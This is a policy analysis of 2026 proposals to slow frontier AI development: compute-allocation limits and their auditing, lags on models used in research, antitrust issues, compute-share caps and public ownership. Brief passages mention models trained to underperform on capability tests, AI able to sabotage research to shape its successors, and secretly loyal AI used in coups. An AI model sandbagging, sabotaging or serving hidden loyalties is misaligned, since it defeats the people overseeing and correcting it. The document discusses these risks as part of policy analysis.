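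The *Los Angeles Times* article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill is in committee and has little chance of passing in the current Congress. Republicans control both chambers, and President Trump opposes broad federal oversight of AI. Some employees of leading AI companies support the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but called for a more measured approach.

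Some critics in the industry object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek an agreement, but the pause would begin without waiting for one. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, they thought the next developer would probably take a couple of years to reach the same point.

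## Proposals to limit how a developer divides its compute

A ceiling on training runs leaves a developer free to use its other chips for experiments, synthetic data and AI agents that write research code, all of which help it build better models. An allocation limit could cover this work too, by restricting the fraction of the developer's compute that goes into making AI more capable.

Interest in such limits grew in the summer of 2026, after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed specific numbers for the limits. The group, which also wrote the AI 2027 forecasts, had spent most of a week on its ideas and called them tentative.

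### A split of 70, 25 and 5 percent

Under the proposal, a frontier developer would use at least 70 percent of its compute to run models for outside customers. At least 25 percent would go to safety research that the developer publishes, or to outside non-profits that work on AI safety. That leaves at most 5 percent for improving capabilities, which includes training new models, running experiments and running the AI agents that help with both.

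Serving customers earns money, so a company could keep much of its revenue while its research slowed. Safety research also needs compute, for experiments and for monitoring models in use, and the 25 percent minimum would protect that compute from the cut. The customer minimum could slow development by itself. At 100 percent it would amount to a pause, since any chip not serving a customer would have to sit idle.

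The proposal would greatly change how Anthropic divides its compute. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At most 27 percent went to paying customers, perhaps another 7 percent to free access, and at least 66 percent to training, research and internal use. Under the proposal, Anthropic would have spent about $6.3 billion of the same budget on customers (instead of $3 billion), $2.2 billion on published safety research and only $450 million on capabilities. Anthropic says customers already want more compute than it can supply, so it could probably sell some of the extra capacity, but perhaps not all of it at current prices.

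The AI Futures Project estimated the effect with its own model of AI progress. It assumed that the limits start when AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. It also assumed that safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would. Capabilities work would then get the equivalent of 10 percent of compute, the same as if the company used 90 percent for customers and had no safety minimum.

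In these projections, progress slows, but most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak. The group would prefer most of it to come later, because it expects the later stages to be more dangerous and because stronger AI could do more safety research during the delay. The projections use the median assumptions of two of the group's members, and nobody has tried such a limit on a real company.

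Giving up a large share of its compute would probably slow a laboratory's progress by much less than the size of the cut suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes several times the compute of the last one.

A fixed percentage also allows more capabilities research every time the company buys chips. A company with 100,000 chips could use 5,000 for this research. It could raise that to 20,000 by expanding to 400,000 chips, provided it found enough customers and did enough safety research. The AI Futures Project would therefore have the government measure the capabilities of each company's models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the percentages. Companies might train models to do badly on these tests, though the group thinks auditors could probably detect this.

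### Tracking what the chips do

A percentage limit needs a reliable record of what every chip is doing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published in November, proposes a way to produce one. Dean and Larsen also co-wrote AI 2027, so the two proposals come from the same small group of people.

The company would first log every job in a database, with the type of chip and the chip-hours used. For a research job, the log would also name the owner, point to the code and data, and link to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For inference, the log would record the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output later feeds into training. It would also include the conversation, unless the customer's terms forbid the company to keep it. For a monitoring job, the log would link to the work that the job monitors.

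Next, the company would convert the hours of its various chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. AI systems and people would share the sorting. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with a company that is under no limit:

| Category | What it contains | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Use through websites, apps and programming interfaces | 19%, plus 2% that later feeds into training |
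| Safeguard classifiers | Models that check for misuse | 4% |
| Capabilities research | All research not in the next category | 64% |
| Non-capabilities research | Research with minimal benefits for capabilities | 4% |
| Idle | Spares, downtime and new equipment not yet in use | 7% |

A sixth category, internal inference, covers the company's own use of its models. The scheme divides this use between capabilities and safety. In a second example, a company that is slowing down gives 20 percent of its compute to capabilities work and 51 percent to customers.

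Every two weeks or so, the company would publish these percentages along with its method, its conversion rates for chips, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and an error estimate. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects outside the capabilities category, chosen at random but with larger projects more likely to be picked. Dean and Larsen would first add the disclosure to the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later move it somewhere with stronger penalties, such as financial reports. They expect chief executives and boards to check the figures carefully if a false one could get them into trouble.

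Finally, an outside auditor would verify the disclosure, which requires a lot of access. thezvi, the newsletter of the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, praises Anthropic and OpenAI for agreeing to admit outside evaluators, but says that, to protect their intellectual property, the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised.

The table also shows that the earlier proposal does not account for idle chips, because its shares of 70, 25 and 5 percent add up to 100. A company with 7 percent of its compute idle could not meet both minimums if the total included every chip it owned. The sensible solution is to count only chips in use. With 7,000 of 100,000 chips idle, the capabilities allowance would be 5 percent of 93,000, or 4,650 chips.

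### Work that is hard to classify

Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. However, their category for other research allows "minimal" effects on capabilities, and they admit that they have no crisp definition. They think the exact boundary does not matter as long as no exempt work inside the company greatly improves capabilities.

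Much safety research also improves capabilities. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could prevent accidents and also make the model a better programmer. If a company used 2,000 chips to develop that method, Dean and Larsen would count them towards capabilities research, while the AI Futures Project would count them towards the 25 percent safety minimum if the company published the results.

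Evaluations have a similar problem. A test of whether a model can write malicious code is a safety measure, but the company can also use the score to choose between two training methods. An auditor watching the test run may not be able to tell how the company will use the score.

Customer use is easy to identify unless the company also trains on it. A paid coding session is ordinary inference, but its transcript may be valuable training data. In the example above, 2 percent of compute is of this kind, and Dean and Larsen add it to the 64 percent for research, for a capabilities total of 66 percent. The AI Futures Project would instead forbid companies to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from others. Both rules address the risk that a company labels capabilities work as something else or has someone else do it.

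Internal use is probably the hardest category to classify, because AI now does so much of the research. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Claude can complete most of the task by itself, under human supervision, in about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development. An employee might ask Claude to fix a billing page, which is office work, and a minute later use the same chips to have it speed up a training program, which is capabilities research. The proposed logs would link each internal request to any research jobs it launched. But if Claude only explains an idea to a researcher, there is no job to link, so an auditor would have to read the conversation to classify it.

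### What a 6 percent error would mean

Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too weak to verify a real slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to hide capabilities work. They argue that extra audit measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even then. This figure is an estimate, since no company has tried the scheme yet. In their summary of the measures, they do not specify what the 6 percent is a share of, which greatly affects what the figure means.

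A company with 100,000 chips and a 5 percent allowance may use 5,000 of them for capabilities research. If it could mislabel work equal to 6 percent of all its compute, it could use another 6,000 unnoticed, for a total of 11,000, more than twice the limit. If the 6 percent refers only to the capabilities compute it reports, the company could hide the use of 300 chips, for a total of 5,300.

On the first reading, a tight allowance is much harder to enforce than a loose one. A company with a 20 percent allowance, as in the second example, would use 26,000 chips instead of 20,000, exceeding the limit by 30 percent. A regulator could not ensure that actual capabilities work stayed below 5 percent even with an allowance of zero, because the undetected 6 percent alone would exceed that level.

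### How to treat safety research

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that rules for counting compute should be hard to game and should not discourage companies from reducing risks. These aims conflict for safety research.

A rule with no exemptions is the easiest to check. If a company were limited to 5,000 chips for all its research, auditors would not need to judge what any project was for. But safety research would then compete with product research for the same chips, and most companies would probably favor products.

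A law could define safety research and exempt any amount of it from the limit. The AI Futures Project thinks regulators would have great difficulty applying the definition, since most research mixes safety work with other work and the company knows far more about it than they do. Companies would also have a reason to contest every doubtful case, because each project an auditor accepted as safety research would free more compute under the limit.

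A cap on the exemption limits the damage from such mistakes. If the company with 100,000 chips could exempt at most 10,000 for safety, its capabilities research could not use more than 15,000 chips, even if it mislabelled every exempt project. The drawback is that the cap would also prevent the company from using 20,000 chips for genuine safety research.

The AI Futures Project's proposal relies mainly on publication to discourage companies from using their safety compute for capabilities research. A company that did so would pay for results that its competitors got for free. Auditors would mostly need to check that the company had published its work, which is much easier than judging the work's purpose. With prior approval, the company could withhold some code, such as code that would reveal a model's design, and its researchers could ask auditors for more exceptions. However, the company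 would have to publish any progress on capabilities.

Publishing the results is a clever solution, but it has drawbacks. To avoid leaks, companies might keep their newest models and methods out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. Publication may also deter the largest developers less than others. If a discovery works only with a million chips, a company that has them loses little by sharing it with rivals that have 50,000. Chinese companies could also read the results.

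Because of such doubts, the group would start with a safety minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to be tolerable even if all of it went to capabilities, and raise it to 25 percent once the publication rules seemed to work. But with a customer minimum of 70 percent, the lower safety minimum would leave 25 percent for capabilities, or 25,000 chips in this example, which is five times the eventual allowance. A regulator could avoid this by starting with a customer minimum of 90 percent and lowering it as the safety minimum rose.

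The customer minimum also caps the safety exemption, since all other work together cannot exceed 30 percent of compute. If the publication rule failed completely, the company could use 30,000 chips for capabilities instead of 5,000. Combining publication with a cap is probably the best of these options, but the cap would have to be lower than 30 percent to be much of a safeguard.

### Limits on the models used for research

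Another approach restricts which models can help with AI research, regardless of how many chips are used. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies should use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for this research. A company could sell a newer model immediately, so the public might be able to use it before the company's own AI researchers could. The rule would also delay the point at which an AI system was capable enough to sabotage the research and shape its successor to serve its own goals.

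People who disagree about how fast AI will progress could still agree on such a lag. The rule is a small burden if progress is slow, because a nine-month-old model is then nearly as good as a new one, but it has a large effect if AI starts to improve itself rapidly and the old model is far behind. In the group's projections, the lag allows faster progress than the compute minimums while AI is relatively weak and slower progress when it is stronger, which is closer to what the group wants.

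Auditors would still have to decide which activities count as AI research. The group would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop these exemptions if they made the rule too complex or too easy to game. Dean and Larsen think their scheme could also help verify a lag, because the logs record which model each internal job used.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a shorter delay. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable but proposes "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait. The authorities could also stop a company from training or deploying a model that reached a certain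 level of capability without matching safety and security measures.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the wait on its own models. The wait starts when training ends and applies only to models that advance the frontier. During that time, Anthropic can still use the model for security and safety research if it has found the model safe to use internally. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Anthropic has separately postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, though smaller research projects have continued.

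The effect of a wait depends on how often new models appear. If a company finishes a frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait keeps the newest model out of research for about 12 percent of the time, and a 90-day wait for 75 percent. A nine-month lag would always keep researchers two or three generations behind. If AI then shortened the interval to 30 days, even the 90-day wait would keep them three generations behind. A fixed wait therefore has more effect as development accelerates, which suits its purpose. However, it does not reduce research compute, and a company could run older models on all its chips in the meantime.

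The 14-day trial has the same weakness as the safety exemption. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work and that no outsider can confirm it delayed pre-training. Outside confirmation may become easier, since Anthropic agreed in October to be assessed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Others think even the longer wait is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that AI safety experts doubt Amodei's plan would stop the most dangerous advances, and that Representative Casar still wants a ban.

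In the long run, the AI Futures Project would replace both the lag and the compute minimums with a limit on risk. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below, for example, 1 percent a month. Unlike a compute split, a risk limit would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design. The group concedes that a government could also abuse a risk limit much more easily to punish a company it disliked, because risk estimates are more subjective than counts of chips.

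### Do such limits protect the leading companies?

Smaller AI companies fear that a slowdown would protect their larger rivals. In September 2026, NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* quoted David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates. He estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best American ones and argues that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model today dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian start-up Cohere, warned that a privately coordinated slowdown would favour the few laboratories with the most compute, capital and distribution. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, said that firms locked out this way might have to sell themselves to a leader or close.

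The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the leading developers also have a financial motive to slow down together. They spend enormous sums on training to keep up with one another, and a joint slowdown would let them all spend less without fear that a rival would overtake them. Anthropic's accounts make this plausible. In the first half of 2026, the company earned about $6.80 for every dollar of compute it used to serve paying customers, while its research earned nothing immediately. A rule that moved compute from research to customers could therefore raise profits for a while if it applied to every leading company, although prices would probably fall as supply grew.

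The objection is much stronger against a freeze of the whole industry than against the AI Futures Project's proposal, which would limit only frontier developers. If the rule did not yet cover Bellamy's institute, the institute could use all its chips for research while the leaders used 5 percent of theirs, and its six-month gap would shrink. The rule would apply to the institute only once it had caught up, and would then make it harder for the institute to overtake the leaders.

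The 70-25-5 split would still favour big companies in two ways. As with the location limits in the 2025 export rule, the allowance grows with the company, so a developer with a million chips could use 50,000 for capabilities, while one with 100,000 could use only 5,000. The customer minimum would also be hardest on laboratories with few customers. A start-up that raised enough money to build a frontier model before it had anything to sell could not meet the 70 percent minimum. A drafter could solve the first problem by giving every company the same number of research chips, and the second by counting chips that a laboratory rents out toward the minimum or by exempting new companies for a few years.

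A government could also wait until a limit is clearly necessary. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, proposes that the government decide in advance when automated AI research becomes too dangerous. Companies would get incentives to move compute from the riskiest research to safety or to the wider use of existing AI only after that point. The paper aims to avoid rules that put cautious laboratories at a disadvantage or that someone could misuse to concentrate power in a few companies. Its approach would spare smaller firms if the danger never came, but it relies on the government noticing in time.

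Foreign rivals are a harder problem, because an American law would not limit their research. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. It expects compute limits to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, twice as long as Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025. If these estimates are right, a domestic limit could last for months but not indefinitely.

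### Antitrust law and voluntary agreements

Companies could adopt these limits without a law, but no company wants to go first. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) explains that every week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. An agreement among the leading developers would remove this fear, but it might be illegal.

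In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his first essay on the subject, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. He also urged companies to start setting standards together while legislators worked on a law, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Later that month, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would delay improvements to the subscriptions the plaintiffs pay for.

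The main American antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that restrain trade unreasonably. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal regardless of its actual effects. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, courts weigh its benefits against its harm to competition. A pact in which four companies each promised to use no more than 5 percent of their compute for capabilities could easily be treated as a bare agreement to restrict output. The companies would face less legal risk if they jointly funded safety research and each set its own pace of development.

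Such a pact may violate antitrust law even if it is well intentioned. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. Holland & Knight adds that the existing statute on joint research gives only partial protection, so companies would need the government to take part or Congress to create an exemption.

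A law that imposed the limit would avoid most of this difficulty, because a company that obeys a law has not made an agreement with its rivals. A company can also act alone, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait. The legality of voluntarily disclosing compute is less clear. Companies could probably publish their figures lawfully if each decided to do so independently, but a report every two weeks would also show each company whether the others were keeping to the limit. The American Conservative makes a similar point about American railway cartels, which lobbied for the publication of rates because it exposed any member that secretly charged less.

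## Proposals aimed at the largest holders of compute and capital

An allocation limit would restrict how a frontier developer uses its chips, however many it has. Other proposals target companies based on how many chips or how much capital they hold, and their sponsors worry mainly about power. One investor has suggested limiting how much compute a single company may own, but reports of his idea give no figure for the limit. Most of the other proposals would supervise the largest companies, break them up or give the public a stake in them.

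### Who has the compute

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three-quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designed. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies.

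Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference combined. The table gives its median figures for December 2025. The shares are based on an assumed world total of 15 million H100-equivalents, which the actual total had passed by January 2026.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | Share of 15 million | Range of the share |
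|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 11.6% | 8.3–14.6% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 10.6% | 6.7–17.0% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 7.9% | 5.6–11.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 6.6% | 4.0–10.9% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 4.1% | 3.7–4.7% |

The ranges reflect Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence intervals for each developer's use, and the world total is also an estimate. By the median figures, the five developers used about 41 percent of the total, which is consistent with Epoch AI's May 2026 finding that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers.

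That may change soon. Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were taking about 30 percent of the compute added in 2026 and would take as much as 40 to 50 percent of the compute added in 2027. The two companies together used about a fifth of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If the world's stock doubled each year, Patel's figures would raise their share to about a quarter by the end of 2026 and roughly a third by the end of 2027.

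### Owning, leasing and using

A company's share of compute depends on whether it is measured by what the company owns or by what its AI laboratory uses. Google owns about 25 percent of the world's compute, or some 3.75 million H100-equivalents on the same total, but its laboratory, Google DeepMind, uses only 10.6 percent. The rest of Google's compute runs its other products or goes to cloud customers, according to Epoch AI. A cap of one-fifth on ownership would put Google about 750,000 H100-equivalents over the limit, while the same cap on DeepMind's use would let the laboratory nearly double its compute.

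The reverse is true of Anthropic, whose share is almost zero when compute is counted by owner but 7.9 percent when it is counted by user. Some of the chips it uses belong to Google. SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, now rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google, so one company can be a supplier, a customer and a competitor at once. A regulator could count each rented chip toward both the owner's share and the user's. The shares would then add up to more than 100 percent, but this would do no harm because the regulator would test each company separately.

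Some compute is hard to assign even if it counts toward whichever company uses it. When another company sells access to a developer's models in its own products, either company could be considered the user of the chips. Anthropic pays for that compute and books all the revenue, whereas OpenAI, before 2026, did not pay for it and booked only 20 percent. Epoch AI follows each company's accounting and thinks the choice may change an estimate by 10 to 25 percent. Adding 25 percent would raise OpenAI's share from 11.6 to 14.5 percent. Counting only research and training, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, would lower the share from 11.6 to 5.8 percent.

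### Supervision above 5 percent

Greg Jensen, managing chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater, proposed in September 2026 that governments supervise the largest holders of compute like systemically important banks. Since the 2008 financial crisis, these banks, whose failure could damage the whole financial system, have had to hold extra capital, undergo stress tests and plan for their own orderly failure. In an interview with the news site The Information, Jensen suggested a threshold of, for example, 5 percent of American or global compute, as 杨 reports in *算力已成不可或缺的基础资源，桥水：应对AI算力巨头进行监管*.

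According to Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater calls for AI tax and public ownership to spread benefits*, his reason is that a few companies could soon control a large part of the world's compute, which he sees as a concentration of economic and strategic power. Crossing the 5 percent threshold would trigger supervision, so a company with 30 percent of the world's compute could keep every chip and buy more as long as it accepted that supervision.

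The published accounts do not describe what the supervision would involve. Bridgewater separately wants officials to interview laboratory employees regularly about the risks of upcoming models. Banking rules would address only part of the problem. Bank supervisors mainly fear that a large bank will fail, whereas Jensen seems to fear at least as much that a large AI company will succeed, which extra capital would do nothing to prevent.

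The proposal also does not specify who counts as the holder of compute. Accounts of the interview refer both to owning compute and to controlling it. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably escape supervision under a test of ownership, but a test of use would cover both, along with Google DeepMind and probably Meta.

It also matters whether the 5 percent threshold applies to American or global compute. SpaceXAI used about 4 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, which is below a global threshold. If three-quarters of the world's compute was in the United States, the American total was 11.25 million H100-equivalents, and 5 percent of that was about 560,000. SpaceXAI's 615,000 would exceed the American threshold if they were all in the United States. The company could later fall below it without giving up any chips if its rivals grew faster.

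In the same interview, Jensen went further and said that a limit on how much compute one company may hold would not be unacceptable. He compared it with position limits, which restrict how much of certain financial contracts one trader may hold. This would be a real cap, and a share cap if the limit were a percentage. 杨's account gives no figure or details on whether rented chips would count or which uses would be exempt.

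### Jayapal's federal charters

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter framework would regulate the structure of AI companies. Every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States (Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI*, 2026). A company that broke its charter's terms could lose its right to operate. Jayapal released the framework on 1 October 2026 and had not introduced it as a bill by the end of November.

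Broadband Breakfast reports that Congress would have to approve charters for companies worth $1 billion or more, while a new National AI Charter Authority would approve charters for smaller ones. Charters would need to be reapproved every ten years. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release, whatever the size of the company.

A company's value is an odd trigger for such a large change in procedure. Investors who pay $100 million for a tenth of a start-up value it at $1 billion, so a company could need the approval of Congress before it had any customers. It could stay below the threshold by borrowing instead of selling shares. Requiring approval by Congress would also give legislators a great deal of influence over individual companies, and those companies a strong reason to lobby.

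The more important part of the framework would separate AI infrastructure from AI systems. Jayapal wants to stop chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them. Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*, compares the idea to the separation of commercial from investment banking after the 1929 crash. When asked, Jayapal said Amazon Web Services would have to choose between its cloud infrastructure and its AI systems and sell one of them.

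Google would face a larger break-up, because chartered AI companies could not take part in search or social media either. Its search business, data centres and DeepMind would presumably need three separate owners. The separation would stop Google from favouring its own models when chips are scarce, but the data-centre company would still own about a quarter of the world's compute, and DeepMind could still rent as much as it could pay for. The separation would also prevent OpenAI and Anthropic from buying their own chips, which both have begun to do, and so keep them dependent on the cloud companies.

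The framework would also forbid cross-equity stakes, shared directors and exclusive bundling deals. This addresses a gap in the state laws, whose affiliate rules apply only when one company controls another. Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft has done the same in OpenAI, without owning a majority. A ban on cross-holdings would be much easier to apply because it does not require proof of control. It would also cut off investment that has funded much of both laboratories' growth.

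The reach of these proposals is unclear because Jayapal has not said which businesses count as AI companies or what the rules would mean for different kinds of corporate group, as Broadband Breakfast notes. Nvidia sells chips but also trains and publishes models, so it might have to give up one or the other. It is also unclear whether a bank that adapts an open model for its own staff would need a charter. If it did, it could not comply with the ban on AI companies owning banks.

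### A public half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders would limit private capital directly. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that carries out his plan, would make large AI companies pay a tax in newly issued shares until the Treasury held 50 percent of each company's equity. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the government, so an investor with 20 million shares would go from owning 20 percent of the company to 10 percent.

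The company would have to issue the new shares in proportion across every class, so a founder whose special shares carried 60 percent of the votes would be left with 30 percent. The company also could not dilute the public stake after the first payment. If it later gave 10 million shares to its employees, it would owe the government another 10 million, and buying shares back would not reduce what it owed.

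The tax would apply to a company with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI data centres, AI computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. Infrastructure includes chips, networking equipment and data storage for AI data centres, so the tax would cover many suppliers that have never trained a model. AI services means developing, distributing or selling models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Unlike the European threshold, that number would change every year to account for better training methods. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, the threshold would fall to about 1.1 × 10^24 operations after two years.

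The bill adds together the receipts of companies under common control, so two sister companies with $120 million each would exceed the threshold. According to a summary with the same title, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would still apply to a company that moved abroad if its management stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders stayed the same. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them within 90 days. Sanders would thus split Google's AI work from its search business but could leave its chips and models together, which Jayapal would not allow.

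An independent commission of seven members, with at most four from one party, would vote the public shares and appoint directors. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Because it would hold exactly half the votes, it could block any proposal but could not pass one that all the private shareholders opposed.

The bill caps private investors' combined ownership of each company at half. It does not stop one billionaire from owning that entire half, or one company from using most of the world's compute. It would also create a new concentration of ownership, since a single public commission would hold half of nearly every large AI company in the country. To address this danger, the bill forbids the commission to use its votes in ways that coordinate competitors, but that rule would be hard to enforce if the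 commission's directors pursued the same safety policy at every company.

The plan would also give companies a strong reason to borrow money instead of selling shares. For every share sold to investors, a company would have to issue another to the government for free, so existing owners would lose about twice as much of their stake as they do now. Heavier debts would make the industry more fragile.

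Bridgewater proposes a milder way to spread ownership, in which the government would tax AI usage at 35 percent and use the revenue to buy shares in leading AI companies for citizens. The tax could raise up to $600 billion by 2030. According to the summary of Sanders's bill, a half stake in the companies the bill covers is worth $7 trillion. At the same prices, $600 billion would buy only about 4 percent of them, which would give the public some income but very little control.

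### Why concentration could threaten democracy

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) makes the most detailed case for worrying about who controls advanced AI. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed the help of many soldiers, officials and workers, and their ability to refuse has been one of the main protections against coups. AI that can do their work would remove that protection, because a leader could replace people who might object with systems that obey.

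Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this might happen. The head of a company or a government could make AI systems openly loyal to one person. Someone inside a developer could build in a secret loyalty, which might survive as each generation of AI helps to train the next and as armies and ministries adopt the systems. A small group could also have exclusive access to AI with unmatched abilities in areas such as hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

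Compute matters most for exclusive access. A developer that can run a very large number of capable AI workers can use them to improve its own models and extend its lead. It can also quickly switch chips from serving customers to internal use. OpenAI used about half of its compute for customers in 2025, so in principle it could roughly double its internal use.

The three researchers recommend rules against using AI to help with coups, checks for secret loyalties in AI systems, and security that even senior executives cannot get around. They also want developers to share information about their models' abilities and their use of compute, and to give several independent parties access to the strongest systems. They say governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and avoid a single centralised AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. They do not ask for a cap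 on any company's share of compute.

Their recommendations address the danger more directly than a share cap would. A company with 10 percent of the world's compute and a much better algorithm could have abilities that no rival could match, and a 20 percent cap would not affect it. But the recommendations work only if outsiders can see what a company does and the company keeps cooperating. If its leaders stopped cooperating, a cap would still offer some protection, since rivals would have enough chips to compete. The two approaches would work better together than either alone.

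### What a share cap could cost

A cap could prevent a company from working at the most efficient scale, but how serious this is depends almost entirely on the cap's level. If the cap were one-fifth of the total of 15 million H100-equivalents, a company could use three million, more than any of the five developers used at the end of 2025. With all of them on one training run at 40 percent of peak speed, it could complete 10^27 FLOP in about ten days. It is hard to argue that such a company would be too small to do good research.

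A 5 percent cap would allow 750,000 H100-equivalents, so OpenAI would have to give up more than half of its compute. Serving its roughly one billion customers took about 870,000, if the even split of 2025 still held in December, so OpenAI would have had to turn some of them away even if it stopped all its research. Turning Jensen's supervision threshold into a cap would cause this problem unless the rule exempted inference.

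Exempting compute used to serve customers would be risky because the same chips can run research agents at night. A narrower exemption might work. Epoch AI points out that when another company runs a developer's models in its own products, the developer may have no operational control over the chips and so be unable to move them to research. A regulator could count that compute toward the company that controls it rather than the developer.

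Some people fear that a cap would intensify the race between developers. A company with a long lead can delay a release for more testing, whereas one with four equal rivals may lose its customers if it waits. A 5 percent cap would create this situation by bringing the four largest developers in the table down to the same amount of compute. A higher cap would preserve today's differences and only stop one company from moving far ahead. A company with a long lead also has no obligation to use it for safety. If the race is the main concern, limits on the pace of research would slow every developer directly, and a government could combine them with a cap.

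A cap's effect on foreign competition depends partly on who buys the chips that a capped company is not allowed to have. If other American companies buy them, a cap on shares of American compute leaves the national total unchanged. But those companies might not buy all the chips. Patel expects SpaceX to lease much of its new capacity to OpenAI and Anthropic because they can pay the highest price. Without these bidders, prices would fall, investors would build fewer data centres, and some chips might go abroad.

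An American cap also could not limit a Chinese company's chips in China. If Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind, as ChinaTalk estimates, a cap that forced the best American laboratory to shrink could erase much of that lead. If no American developer had reached the cap when it was introduced, it would affect the lead only once a company approached a fifth of the total, and by then the lead might have changed.

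More holders of compute could also mean more companies with dangerous models. If companies used all of the world's compute, a one-fifth cap would require at least five of them and a 5 percent cap at least 20. Each of those 20 would have enough chips to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in less than six weeks. Each would also need to protect its model from theft, and some would probably do it badly. Safety rules could apply to all of them, but 20 companies would be much harder for a regulator to inspect than five.

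A cap spreads chips, but people can use a model without having the chips to train it or a copy of its weights. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want several independent parties to have access to the strongest systems. A developer could provide this access through its own servers, with safeguards. This would reduce one group's advantage without creating another 15 frontier laboratories, but the other parties could not keep the system running if the developer cut them off.

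## The cap on American television audiences and the UHF discount

No government has capped any one company's share of compute, so the evidence on how such caps work in practice comes from older industries, such as American television. In 1985 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, limited the share of the country's households that one owner's stations could reach. By August 2026, when the FCC voted to abolish the limit, a discount in the counting rules let some owners reach up to twice as many households as the cap seemed to allow.

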